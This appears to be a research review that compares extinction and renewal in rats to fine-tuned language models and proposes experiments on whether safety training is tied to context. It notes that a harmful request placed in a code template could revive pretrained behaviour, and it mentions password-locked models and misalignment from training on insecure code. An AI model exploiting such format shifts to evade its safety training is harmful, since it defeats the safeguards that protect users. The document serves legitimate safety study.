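# Extinction and renewal as a model for fine-tuned behaviour in language models

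## Extinction, context and the question about fine-tuned models

Renewal is the return of a response that training had removed, when the surroundings change. In a simple example, an experimenter puts a rat in a box, sounds a tone and follows it with a brief shock through the floor. After several pairings, the rat freezes whenever it hears the tone. The experimenter then moves the rat to a second box, which looks and feels different, and sounds the tone many times without a shock until the freezing stops. When the experimenter sounds the tone in a third box, where the rat has never experienced the tone or the shock, the rat freezes again.

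In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), the psychologist Mark Bouton explained results of this kind by the order of the two lessons. The rat's first lesson, that the tone means shock, carries over to new places, while its second, that the tone is harmless, stays largely tied to the box where the rat learned it. Developers also train language models in stages, and they rely on the later stages to make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a model's later lessons are similarly tied to their context, it could behave well in the settings used in training and lapse in others.

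### Terms from the conditioning laboratory

Conditioning trains an animal or person by following a cue, such as a tone, with an outcome, such as shock or food. Extinction means presenting the conditioned cue without that outcome until responding falls. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) lists mammals, birds, fish, amphibians, insects and molluscs among the animals that show extinction.

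Context is the background in which learning or testing happens. In rat experiments it is usually the chamber the rat is in. *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning* describes each context as a chamber with its own combination of sights, textures and other features. Bouton's list of contexts also includes drug states, moods, hunger, recent events and the passage of time. For example, rats that lose a fear while on a tranquilliser show it again once the drug has worn off.

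Researchers name renewal experiments by the contexts of first training, second training and test, in that order. The three-box experiment is an ABC design. In an ABA design, the animal returns to the original box for the test. In an AAB design, both lessons happen in one box and the test in another. According to Bouton, ABA renewal is the strongest, ABC renewal is weaker, and AAB renewal is the hardest to detect. The ABC result is still the best evidence for his account. A rat tested in box A might be afraid simply because it received shocks there. It never received shocks in box C, so fear can return there only if the first lesson carries over to a new box better than the second.

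On this account, extinction gives the cue a second, conflicting meaning without erasing the first. The cue becomes ambiguous, and the context determines which meaning the animal acts on. The second meaning works as an exception to a rule and applies in the place where the animal learned it. Anselme and Güntürkün likewise describe the original memory as largely independent of context and the extinction memory as dependent on it. The difference is one of degree. Bouton cites experiments in which conditioning that had carried over freely to other contexts became more dependent on context after extinction.

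### How language models learn in stages

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights, small by commercial standards, on 600 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and other text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards, and can turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. After training, developers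 usually leave the weights fixed, so the model uses the same weights to answer a chat message, complete a program or operate software. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, changes from one use to the next.

That suggests an analogy with fine-tuned models. A model's pretrained defaults, meaning what it would do with a prompt after pretraining alone, correspond to the first-learned response. Its fine-tuned behaviour corresponds to the second-learned response, and the prompt, its format and the task to the box. Suppose a pretrained model tends to continue a request for burglary advice by giving the advice, as some web pages would, and safety training in ordinary chat teaches it to refuse. A user then places the same request inside a template for computer code. If the refusal is an exception that holds for chat, the older behaviour should come back, and a developer who tested only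 in chat would have had no warning.

Fine-tuning normally teaches a new response, whereas extinction only withholds an outcome. The animal-learning procedure most like fine-tuning is therefore counterconditioning, in which a tone that once came before shock now comes before food. Renewal also occurs after counterconditioning, so this difference weakens the comparison only slightly, and less than other differences do.

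Pretraining covers very many contexts, while a rat's conditioning usually happens in one box. Behaviour learned in many contexts should generalise better than behaviour learned in one, regardless of which was learned first. Pretraining also uses far more data than later training, and that alone could make early behaviour durable. *Language Models Resist Alignment (2024)* contains a derivation to that effect. It concerns a model that has learned two datasets, one *k* times the size of the other, and is then disturbed by a little further training. Under the paper's assumptions about how text is distributed, the model's fit to the smaller dataset worsens at a rate on the order of *k* times the rate for the larger one. If the larger dataset is pretraining and the smaller is safety training, the model's fit to safety training worsens faster. The derivation treats all the data as one pool, so the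 result doesn't depend on the order of learning.

Fine-tuning need not conflict with pretraining. A model that learns to put its answers in a particular layout may have no earlier habit that conflicts with the new one. Without two conflicting meanings, the cue is not ambiguous, and Bouton's account does not predict how far the new habit will spread.

Animals and neural networks also differ in how quickly they learn. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments (2025)* notes that animals often pick up a new rule in a couple of trials and can quickly regain an extinguished behaviour when the reward returns. It lists both among the properties of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train and behave.

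Time is a harder case. For an animal, the passing of days is itself a change of context, but a model with fixed weights has no obvious equivalent. Such a model may still keep some record of when it learned things. *Fresh in memory (2025)* fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another, then trained it to report which stage a given name had come from. The model answered correctly for 79.8% of names held back from that last round of training. The stage of training could therefore in principle serve as a context, although the experiment does not show whether models use this information in ordinary operation.

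### Three predictions and the order swap

If the correspondence holds, it makes three predictions about a model that has learned two conflicting lessons:

1. First-learned behaviour survives a change of context.
2. Second-learned behaviour weakens when the context changes.
3. Swapping the order of the same two lessons, with amounts matched, swaps which one is tied to its context.

Evidence for the first two is easy to find but hard to interpret, because explanations other than the order of learning also fit it. If a pretrained habit shows up in every format a tester tries, it may be robust because it was learned first, or because it was practised over hundreds of billions of tokens or in many formats. If a fine-tuned refusal fails outside chat, it may fail because it was learned second, or because all the examples were chats, in which case a first lesson taught only in chat would have failed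 in the same way. Refusing a request may also be harder to generalise than granting one.

Only swapping the order of the lessons can separate the effect of order from the effects of content, number of examples and variety of contexts. If those three stay the same for each lesson, any change in which lesson carries over to new contexts must come from the order. Bouton describes counterconditioning experiments in rats that used both orders. When a tone was paired with shock in box A and then with food in box B, returning the rats to A revived the fear. When food came first, returning them to the original box revived the food response. The second lesson failed to hold in both cases, but these were ABA tests, so the original box may have helped to bring back whatever the rats had learned there.

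A version for language models would do better to test in a third context, and to begin with a cue as neutral as a tone is to an untrained rat. Refusal is a poor choice for that purpose, because pretraining has already given the model some leaning on harmful requests. An invented word would serve. Say that one lesson teaches a model that a "velmar" is a tool and the other that it is a plant. One lesson comes as chat and the other inside a code template, with equal numbers of examples, and the test asks for a news article about a velmar. Four groups of models cover both orders of the lessons and both assignments of format. Each rival explanation then predicts its own pattern of answers in the news article:

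| First lesson | Second lesson | If first-learned behaviour travels | If "tool" is easier to generalise | If the latest lesson wins | If news resembles chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, in chat | Plant, in code | Tool | Tool | Plant | Tool |
| Plant, in chat | Tool, in code | Plant | Tool | Tool | Plant |
| Tool, in code | Plant, in chat | Tool | Tool | Plant | Plant |
| Plant, in code | Tool, in chat | Plant | Tool | Tool | Tool |

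The first two rows alone would not be enough, because the answers there would be the same whether order had an effect or the test format happened to resemble chat. The two explanations predict different answers only in the lower rows. The models also need a test in the format of their second lesson, where they should give the second meaning. If a model fails that test, it never properly learned the second lesson, and its answer in the news article can't be used to draw conclusions about context.

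### What published experiments cover

By early December 2026, eight searches of the main preprint server for machine learning and one of the wider web had found no study that runs this full design on a language model, though they may have missed one. They did find several experiments that contain parts of the design.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the closest match in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, which can cause bad behaviour on unrelated questions, and then on examples of helpful, harmless chat. They tested the models with plain questions and with a prompt that resembled the coding data. The experiment therefore included two conflicting lessons and a change of context. But the insecure code always came first, so the result cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of what each lesson taught.

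*Language Models Resist Alignment* does reverse the order. In its main experiments on film reviews, models learned to write positive text and then negative text; in a follow-up, the negative text came first. Under both orders, models showed the predicted rebound, quickly losing the first lesson once training on the opposite one began. The tests used the same kind of prompt throughout, so they provide evidence about how easily a lesson is lost, but not about whether it is tied to a context. The main experiments also used unequal amounts of data, with 1,000 to 10,000 examples for the first lesson and 100 to 2,000 for the second.

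Two studies vary order within pretraining. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion weights on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second. Models that did not begin with English ended up worse at predicting it, which is good evidence that early data can have a lasting effect. Still, German does not contradict English in the way that "safe" contradicts "shock", and the models that began with English saw more of it in total, though Harwani and Zheng report that learning had largely levelled off by the end of each half. Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of amount.

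The online post *Narrow finetuning is different* makes a looser comparison, between putting a dataset at the end of training and spreading it evenly through pretraining. In the discussion of the post, a researcher who had worked on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, recalled a toy test of this sort. The result was more fragile when it came from fine-tuning than when the model had been trained that way from scratch. This fits the second prediction, but spreading the data out changes how concentrated it is as well as when the model trains on it.

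Small neural networks other than language models have shown renewal. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, trained a simulated robot to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze under red light. They then removed the reward under white light, and then restored the red light, with 300 trials in each phase. The robot went back to the formerly rewarded arm, although nobody had programmed it to represent context. Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found the same in a more complex maze. The old behaviour did not return in their control, where the light never changed.

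These networks learn by the same basic method as language models, repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error, so renewal does not require an animal brain. In the robot of Walther and colleagues, however, renewal depended on the size of its memory. The robot stored past experiences and trained on random samples of them, and it showed renewal when the store could hold 5,000 experiences but not when it could hold only 150. With the larger store, the robot could keep practising the rewarded lesson while it learned that the reward had gone, so the two lessons partly overlapped. Language models are often fine-tuned without further training on the pretraining data, and in that respect they are closer to the robot with the small store. Both studies returned the robot to its original context for the test, and neither reports a test in a third context or a run with the lessons reversed.

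## Rats whose extinguished fear returned in another box

In 1979, long before anyone simulated renewal in a robot, Bouton and Bolles reported that rats which had learned fear in one box and lost it in a second became afraid again both in the first box and in a third. The claim that first lessons carry over better than second ones rests largely on an experiment Bouton and King published four years later, which tracked fear after each change of box.

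### Moving rats after conditioning and after extinction

To measure a rat's fear of a cue, experimenters often train the rat to press a lever for food and then record how much less it presses during the cue. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, used a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total during the cue and an equal period just before it. A rat that presses 30 times in the minute before a one-minute cue and 10 times during it scores 10/40, or 0.25. A score of 0 means that the rat stopped pressing during the cue, and 0.5 means that the cue made no difference.

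Bouton and King also used suppression as their measure. *Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, by Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, describes the first experiment in Bouton and King's 1983 paper. All the rats heard a tone paired with shock in box A until the tone reliably frightened them. One group then heard the tone without shock in box A, and another heard it without shock in box B, which was different but equally familiar. The remaining rats had no extinction. Finally, every rat heard the tone in box A. Rats that had lost their fear in A showed very little fear, while rats that had lost it in B showed a great deal. On the first test trial, the rats from box B were as afraid as those that had never had extinction.

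The extinction phase also tested whether conditioned fear carried over to a new box. The rats moved to B had previously heard the tone only in A, yet throughout extinction their fear was indistinguishable from that of the rats that stayed in A. Returning them to A after extinction brought their fear back, even though the earlier move to B had no measurable effect on it.

This comparison also counts against some simpler explanations of why fear returned in A. The rats might have come to fear box A itself, which would have added to whatever fear of the tone remained. Or they might have learned to fear the combination of the tone and box A. In either case, the tone should have caused less fear in B than in A from the start of extinction, and it did not.

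Box B might instead have become a general safety signal, and so have hidden the rats' fear of the tone without changing it. Bouton and King tested this with a light they had also paired with shock. After the tone's extinction, they presented the light without shock in box B to all the groups. If box B had become a general safety signal, the rats that had already undergone extinction there should have lost their fear of the light fastest. Nelson and colleagues report that the groups did not differ measurably.

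A more recent experiment, the first in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, had a similar result. In it, 32 rats received five pairings of tone and shock in box A, then heard the tone alone 15 times a day for four days in box B. On the first test trial, 30 of them froze more to the tone in A than in B. The rats then learned to fear a click in another box and froze equally to it in A and B, so neither box was frightening or reassuring by itself. Half of the rats had spent 27 days in their home cages between conditioning and extinction, and the other half had waited one day. The longer wait had no detectable effect on freezing during extinction, which suggests that the fear learned in A survived the delay as well as the change of box.

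A change of context can weaken a conditioned response even when the response has never been extinguished, as in the experiments by Hall and Honey that Bouton and Ricker cite. Bouton's claim is therefore that a change of context weakens extinction more than it weakens the original conditioning.

### Why ABC and AAB renewal are better evidence than ABA

A hypothetical case shows what each design can prove. Suppose Bouton is wrong, and conditioning and extinction both lose a fifth of their strength whenever a rat leaves the box where it learned them. Conditioning in A gives fear a strength of 100 there. Extinction then grows until it exactly cancels the fear in the box where extinction takes place. The rat's behaviour depends on the fear left after subtracting extinction.

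| Design | Fear in the extinction box | Extinction needed to cancel it | Fear in the test box | Extinction in the test box | Fear left in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 80 | 80 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| ABC | 80 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| AAB | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

ABA renewal is the strongest in the table, even though conditioning and extinction are equally tied to the boxes where they were learned. Returning the rat to A restores conditioning to full strength, while extinction, which was learned in B, is weaker there. An ABA result alone therefore cannot show that extinction transfers less well than conditioning.

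The ABC design removes the advantage of returning to A, but the table still leaves a little fear in box C, because fear was already weaker in B and extinction had less to cancel. ABC renewal supports Bouton's claim when combined with the other half of Bouton and King's result, that fear is as strong in B as it was in A. If fear is also as strong in C, as it presumably is, it can return there only because extinction has lost strength. The second experiment of *Robust renewal* found ABC renewal in 29 of 32 rats on the first test trial.

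AAB renewal needs no such support. The rat undergoes both conditioning and extinction in box A and is then tested in box B, so fear can return only if the change of box weakens extinction more than conditioning. This makes AAB the most informative kind of renewal, and the table suggests why it is also the hardest to detect.

Two earlier experiments in Bouton's laboratory had failed to find this return of fear. Bouton and Ricker thought neither had been a fair test. In one, the rats had gone through extra tests with another cue before the critical test, and they had not spent equal time in the two boxes. In the other, an equipment failure left only four rats in a group that could have shown the effect.

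In their first experiment, Bouton and Ricker trained 16 rats to press a lever for food in two boxes, one scented with vinegar and the other with a menthol rub. The cue was a minute of complete darkness, chosen in part because it should seem the same in any box. Over three days in box A, the darkness ended in a brief shock 12 times. Over the next four days, again in A, it came 32 times without a shock. The average suppression ratio was 0.15 on the last conditioning trial and statistically indistinguishable from 0.5 by the last extinction trial. Each rat then experienced the darkness four times in each box, half starting in A and half in B. The rats suppressed their pressing significantly more in B, where they had never experienced the darkness or a shock before these tests.

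Surprise could have caused some of that pause, since rats stop pressing when something unexpected happens. Bouton and Ricker therefore paired a tone with food in their second experiment and counted how often the rats put their heads into the food cup, which surprise should interrupt. The count fell from an average of 10.54 on the last conditioning trial to 0.36 on the last extinction trial. In the tests, the rats then went to the cup more in the second box than in the first.

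The third experiment addressed evidence against Bouton's view. In 1984 Lovibond, Preston and Mackintosh had found ABA renewal in one experiment, but not in another where rats had received the same kind of training in both boxes, with different cues. This suggested that renewal might depend on the boxes having different histories. Bouton and Ricker gave one group of rats conditioning and extinction with darkness in A, and matching conditioning and extinction with a noise in B. Fear of the darkness still clearly returned in B, by about as much as in a group that had no noise training, though 16 rats across the two groups were too few to rule out a moderate difference between them.

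AAB renewal remains less dependable than the other kinds. *Sex differences in the immediate extinction deficit and renewal of extinguished fear* reports it in male rats but not in females. Sex alone can't explain the mixed results, because all the rats in Bouton and Ricker's first experiment were female, as were most of those in their other two. The test box was also new to the rats in the later study, whereas Bouton and Ricker's rats had spent as much time in B as in A.

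### Lever-pressing that came back

Renewal also occurs with actions that an animal performs to obtain a reward. To extinguish lever-pressing, for example, experimenters leave the lever available but stop rewarding presses. Bouton describes an experiment by Crombag and Shaham in which rats pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine during 10 sessions, then had 20 extinction sessions without the drug. Rats that moved to a new box for extinction pressed as often as those that stayed, so the learned pressing transferred fully. When the rats that had moved returned to the original box, their pressing recovered to roughly its level at the start of extinction. Crombag and Shaham did not find AAB renewal, however, and neither did two other groups that looked for it in lever-pressing.

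Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011), in *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, found that extinguished lever pressing returned outside the extinction box. Their rats earned food pellets by pressing a lever, then had four half-hour sessions in which pressing earned nothing. Each rat then had a ten-minute test in the extinction box and another in a different box. In the ABA group, which had been trained in one box and extinguished in another, pressing was more than ten times as frequent in the original box as in the extinction box. In the AAB group, which had been trained and extinguished in the same box, pressing was 67% more frequent in the second box. The AAB effect was much smaller, but all 16 rats in each group pressed more outside the extinction box. In a separate experiment, 15 of 16 rats showed ABC renewal, in which training, extinction and testing each take place in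 a different box.

Contrary to the usual pattern, rats in this series that moved to a new box after learning to press the lever pressed less there than rats that stayed, so the first lesson was also partly tied to its box. Small differences between the levers may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the ABC result is weaker evidence here than it is for fear, because a loss of this kind produces ABC renewal in the table above. The AAB result is harder to dismiss. Pressing increased in a box where the first lesson was, if anything, at a disadvantage, so the change of box must have weakened extinction even more.

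Experimenters who had failed to find AAB renewal had often used more extinction, so Bouton, Todd and colleagues compared 12 extinction sessions with 4. The longer extinction lowered pressing overall but did not detectably reduce the difference between the boxes. Fourteen of 16 rats pressed more in the second box after 12 sessions, compared with 13 of 16 after 4.

They also tried to weaken ABA renewal by putting some rats in the original box, without the lever, for four sessions after every extinction session elsewhere. If the rats had pressed again merely because they associated that box with food, these sessions should have weakened the renewal. All 16 rats that had them still pressed more in the original box, and so did all 16 rats that didn't have them.

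### Renewal after long extinction

If renewal occurred only after brief extinction, it might just mean that the experimenter had stopped too soon. Bouton and Swartzentruber therefore gave rats 84 extinction trials after only 8 conditioning trials. The rats stopped showing fear after about 20 extinction trials, and the other 64 produced no visible change. The fear still returned when the rats went back to the conditioning box. According to Bouton, other studies have found ABA and ABC renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and one found at least as much ABA renewal after 100 trials as after 20. In a later experiment, 800 extinction trials did weaken the effect.

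With more extinction training, AAB renewal, the most demanding test, disappears before ABA renewal, at least for fear. In *Renewal of Formerly Conditioned Fear in Rats after Extensive Extinction Training*, Tamai and Nakajima paired a tone with shock 24 times, and the rats' fear was gone by the 32nd extinction trial. ABA renewal occurred after both 72 and 112 extinction trials, while AAB renewal occurred after 72 but not 112. The lever-pressing result therefore does not hold everywhere, and long extinction can become less dependent on the box where it took place.

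### Other ways an extinguished response returns

Renewal is one of several effects that are hard to explain if extinction erases the original learning.

The oldest of them is spontaneous recovery, in which a response comes back after a delay. Pavlov described it in 1927. On the first test trial after the delay, responding can be as strong as it was at the end of conditioning, though it is usually weaker on the second. The original learning must have survived extinction, because the animal wasn't retrained during the delay. Recovery after a delay doesn't show whether the animal has lost the memory of extinction or just failed to recall it. Brooks and Bouton found that presenting a brief signal from the extinction sessions just before the test reduced the recovery. The same method reduced ABA renewal. The animals probably still had the memory of extinction, because a reminder could hardly restore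 a memory that was gone.

If the passage of time changes the context, spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal. The evidence for this is mixed. *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* (Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, 2006) describes rats whose extinction trials came 4 minutes apart. Their responding recovered after a 16-minute gap. Rats whose trials came 16 minutes apart showed no recovery after the same gap, which is the expected result if the spacing of trials is part of the context. A change from 16-minute spacing to a 4-minute gap should then also have produced recovery, but it did not.

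Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the animal meets the outcome again without the cue. After a rat's fear of a tone has been extinguished, a few shocks without the tone can bring the fear back. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only when the rats received the shocks in the box where they were tested, which suggests that the box had become dangerous and that this danger revived the tone's earlier association with shock. Westbrook and colleagues (2002), in *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus*, also produced reinstatement by shocking rats in the extinction box and testing them in a different one, so the shocks need not occur in the test box. They suggest that the rats had associated the tone with the extinction box, so learning that the box was dangerous also made them fear the tone.

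A comparison in Bouton's 1984 work on reinstatement is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction erases learning. Bouton compared two cues that rats feared equally. Fear of one had been partly extinguished, while fear of the other had reached the same low level through conditioning alone. When Bouton then made the test box dangerous, only fear of the extinguished cue rose. If extinction simply subtracted from what the rats had learned, their fear of both cues should have changed in the same way.

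Reacquisition is weaker evidence that the first lesson survives extinction. Napier and colleagues found that rabbits relearned an extinguished eye-blink response faster than other rabbits learned the response to a new cue, as though part of the first lesson had survived. Relearning can also be slower than first learning, particularly in fear conditioning and after many extinction trials. If extinction erased the first lesson completely, the animal should relearn at the same speed as a beginner. However, animals are also slow to learn about a cue that they have repeatedly met without consequence, even if it never signalled anything before. Slow reacquisition could come from that familiarity, so by itself it is poor evidence that the first lesson survives.

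Bouton explains why relearning after extinction can be fast or slow by treating recent trials as part of the context. During conditioning, each pairing of cue and outcome usually follows other pairings. The first pairings after extinction therefore recreate some of the original background and bring the response back quickly. Relearning is slow if other features of the situation still remind the animal of extinction. From this, Bouton and colleagues predicted that occasional pairings during extinction would become part of its background too, making later pairings less able to revive the response. In one experimental procedure, they paired the cue with food on an eighth of the extinction trials. This reduced responding less than ordinary extinction did, but it slowed relearning.

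Renewal and reinstatement also occur after counterconditioning, in which a cue is paired with a new outcome instead of merely losing its old one. Brooks and colleagues found that a few shocks revived the fear a tone had once caused, even after the tone had come to signal food. Bouton (1993), in *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning*, applied the idea that both memories survive to both extinction and counterconditioning.

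A similar pattern appears when an animal practises for longer and the outcome stays the same. A rat that has recently learned to press a lever for a pellet will press less if the pellet is made repulsive by pairing it with sickness. After enough practice, the rat may keep pressing out of habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews evidence that a change of context can make such a rat sensitive to the pellet's value again. The habit, which developed second, suppressed the earlier way of responding without erasing it, and depends more on context.

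### A link that needs both cue and context

In Bouton's model of extinction, two links connect the animal's memory of the cue to its memory of the outcome. Conditioning creates an excitatory link, which the tone alone can activate, bringing shock to mind. Extinction leaves that link in place and adds an inhibitory one that counteracts it. The inhibitory link becomes active only when the animal hears the tone in the extinction context. Bouton and Ricker compare this arrangement to an AND gate, an electronic component that gives an output only when it receives both of its inputs.

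A small formula expresses the same idea. Let *E* be the strength of the excitatory link and *I* the strength of the inhibitory link, and let *b* be 1 in the extinction context and 0 anywhere else. When the animal meets the cue, its response is

response = *E* − *b* × *I*

In the extinction box *b* is 1, and after full extinction *I* is as large as *E*, so the response is zero. In any other box, whether or not conditioning happened there, *b* is 0 and the response is *E* again. The model therefore predicts AAB renewal, which is why Bouton and Ricker looked for it.

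The extinction box helps activate an inhibitory link specific to one cue, which explains why experimenters find no sign that the box reduces fear in general. It doesn't reduce fear of a light or a click that was never extinguished there. Researchers call such a context a negative occasion setter because it signals when a particular cue will not be followed by its usual outcome.

The model describes how the links differ but not why. According to *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation* (2009), one of Bouton's suggestions was that context gains control when a cue acquires a new meaning, perhaps because the animal starts paying attention to its surroundings. Extinction experiments cannot test this suggestion because the inhibitory link is always learned second.

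A broader weakness is that the term "context" is so broad. If boxes, drugs, delays and recent trials all count, almost any recovery can be called renewal after it happens. The account is better supported where it predicted a result in advance, as it did with AAB renewal and with occasional pairings during extinction. Its simplest form wrongly predicted a recovery after the change from 16 minutes to 4.

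The formula also predicts that fear will return in full, but reports differ on whether it does. Nelson and colleagues write that the returning rats in Bouton and King's first experiment matched the never-extinguished rats on the first test trial. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues cite the same 1983 paper for the finding that renewed responding falls short of the never-extinguished level. Both statements could be true if renewed fear begins high but fades faster than fear that was never extinguished. Renewed fear can be brief. In *Robust renewal*, the difference between the boxes lasted for the first three of five test trials in the ABA experiment and the first two in the ABC experiment.

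Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues conclude that extinction is only partly specific to its context, and they offer two possible reasons. The rats may treat the new box as somewhat like the extinction box, so that *b* falls to, say, 0.3 instead of 0. Or some of what they learn in extinction may not depend on context. If similarity is responsible, renewal should grow as the new box becomes less like the extinction box, until fear returns in full. If some of the learning doesn't depend on context, some of the loss of fear should persist however different the new box is.

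## A tone trained to signal both food and no food

Extinction differs from the conditioning before it in at least three ways. It is inhibitory (it teaches the animal that an outcome won't come), it is learned second, and it gives the cue a meaning that conflicts with an earlier one. Any of these could explain why extinction depends so much on context. If the reason is that extinction is inhibitory, the comparison with fine-tuning may hold only for training that suppresses a behaviour, such as teaching a model to refuse. If the reason is that extinction is learned second, the comparison should hold for any fine-tuning that contradicts pretraining. If conflicting meanings are enough, even behaviour a model learned first could become tied to its context once the model has learned something that contradicts it.

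### Inhibition learned first

Bouton suggested in 1993 that inhibitory learning might be inherently sensitive to context. In extinction the inhibition is always learned second, but conditioned inhibition training can teach it first. The experimenter gives food after a light alone, but not after the light and a tone together. The rat learns that the tone means no food, although the tone has never signalled food.

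In experiments published in 1994 and 1997, Bouton and James Byron Nelson moved rats to a new box after this kind of training. Nelson, Lombas and Léon report in *Appetitive conditioning is not context specific when learned during extinction* that the inhibition carried over to the new box with no observable loss. So inhibition need not be tied to the place where an animal learned it, at least when rats are learning about food.

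Nelson tested the effect of training order in 2002. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone meant no food before Nelson paired it with food. For the comparison groups, the tone either came with food from the start or was absent from the first phase. In a different but equally familiar box, the rats with earlier inhibitory training responded much less to the tone, while the other rats did not. A second experiment reversed the phases and tested the inhibition, which was also more sensitive to a change of box when the rats had learned it second.

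Each kind of learning thus became tied to its box when it came second. These results fit an effect of order well, but ambiguity could also have produced them, because only the rats tested on a second lesson had learned two meanings for the tone.

### Both orders with an equally ambiguous tone

To remove this confound, Nelson ran two more experiments, published in 2009, in which every rat learned both meanings of the tone. The groups are named for the order of their training. E stands for excitatory training, in which food followed the tone, and I stands for inhibitory training, in which the tone signalled no food.

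| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Expected effect of a new box if second lessons are more tied to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEE | No food | Food | Food | Large |
| EIE | Food | No food | Food | Small |
| EII | Food | No food | No food | Large |
| IEI | No food | Food | No food | Small |

The first experiment compared IEE with EIE in 32 rats, across two replications with eight rats per group in each. All training with the tone took place in box A. The main excitatory phase contained 96 pairings of tone and food. In the inhibitory phase, the tone came 168 times with a light and 28 times alone, always without food. Both groups then had 36 more pairings of tone and food, and by the end they responded to the tone equally. The rats spent as much time in box B, where flashing lights signalled food, so the two boxes were equally familiar and equally good places to eat.

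Nelson then presented the tone without food in both boxes, and the rats visited the food cup less often in B. The difference was statistically significant in both the first replication (F(1,14) = 4.97, p = 0.04) and the second (F(1,14) = 7.35, p = 0.017). The size of the drop did not differ reliably between the groups, and the trend went against Nelson's prediction. In the second replication, Nelson detected a drop on seven of the eight trials in the first test session for group EIE, but on only one trial in the whole test for group IEE.

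EIE and IEE also differed in how recently they had learned that the tone meant no food. EIE learned this just before the final phase, and Nelson suggests that the fresher memory may have made the change of box more disruptive. Swapping the order of two lessons always changes how recent each one is, which could have hidden a modest effect of order here.

The second experiment compared EII with IEI, again with 32 rats in two replications. This time the final phase was inhibitory, and the test paired the tone with food in both boxes. If inhibition lost strength in B, the rats should learn to respond faster there, and they did (F(1,28) = 11.23, p = 0.002). In the first test session, both groups showed the effect. In the second, only EII did, as Nelson had predicted, but this may have been a ceiling effect, because the IEI rats were probably already responding about as much as they could in both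 boxes. In the first session, where neither group was near that limit, the effect tended to be larger in IEI.

Nelson concluded that a lesson does not become tied to its context simply because it comes second. But with only 16 rats per group in each experiment, an effect that the box had on all the rats was much easier to detect than a moderate difference between the groups, so the results do not show that the two orders were equal. Neither experiment included rats for which the tone had only one meaning. The conclusion that ambiguity made the rats sensitive to the box therefore relies on earlier studies with nearly identical equipment, in which a tone that had only ever signalled food kept its effect in a new box.

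The result also may not apply directly to renewal, because animals in a renewal experiment get no further training in their first lesson after extinction. The EIE rats did, and this retraining may have taught them something new instead of restoring what they first knew. If so, both groups' final lesson came late and conflicted with something they had learned before. Miller, Laborda and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing the context specificity of extinction and latent inhibition*, read Nelson's experiments as evidence for a broader rule that anything an animal learns in conflict with earlier learning is tied to the context in which it was learned, whether it comes second or third. Order still matters under that rule, because a first lesson cannot conflict with earlier learning.

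An experiment with people supports the emphasis on conflict. In 2007 Nelson and Callejas-Aguilera taught people what happened when imaginary plant nurseries used various garden products. When a product first led to a bug infestation and later to both bugs and weeds, what people had learned about the weeds carried over to another nursery, even though they had learned it second. When the product later led to weeds alone, contradicting the first lesson, their knowledge of the weeds depended heavily on the nursery. By analogy, fine-tuning that adds to what a model does should carry over to new contexts better than fine-tuning that reverses it.

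### Attention to the context

In the attentional theory of context processing, an ambiguous cue also affects learning about other cues. Rosas, Callejas Aguilera and colleagues (2006), in *Revision of retrieval theory of forgetting*, proposed that learning becomes tied to its context when something, such as an ambiguous cue, makes the learner pay attention to that context. While the attention lasts, everything learned there becomes tied to the context, including learning about cues that have only ever had one meaning.

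Rosas and Callejas-Aguilera had found this pattern in people who learned which foods made imaginary customers ill in a particular restaurant. As long as each food kept the same effect, the knowledge carried over to another restaurant. When the effect of one food changed, knowledge about other foods became tied to the restaurant too, even though their effects had stayed the same. In a separate task about garden products and flowers, what people learned depended on context only if the restaurant task had included extinction.

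Darby and Pearce's earlier version of the idea relied on surprise at the missing outcome. Nelson, Lombas and Léon object that the first few shocks or food pellets in conditioning are also surprising, yet conditioning usually transfers to other contexts. An explanation based on ambiguity avoids this problem because a cue has only one meaning during initial conditioning.

But their own experiments with rats went against the theory. They paired flashing lights with food, then began pairing a tone with food. For half of the 16 rats, the lights also appeared in the tone sessions, but without food. According to the theory, this extinction should have made the rats' response to the tone depend on the box as well. In a different box, the rats that had experienced extinction responded to the tone more than the others on 18 of 20 test trials. A larger experiment, with 14 rats in each of four groups,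 found a weaker tendency in the same direction, on 15 of 20 trials in the different box.

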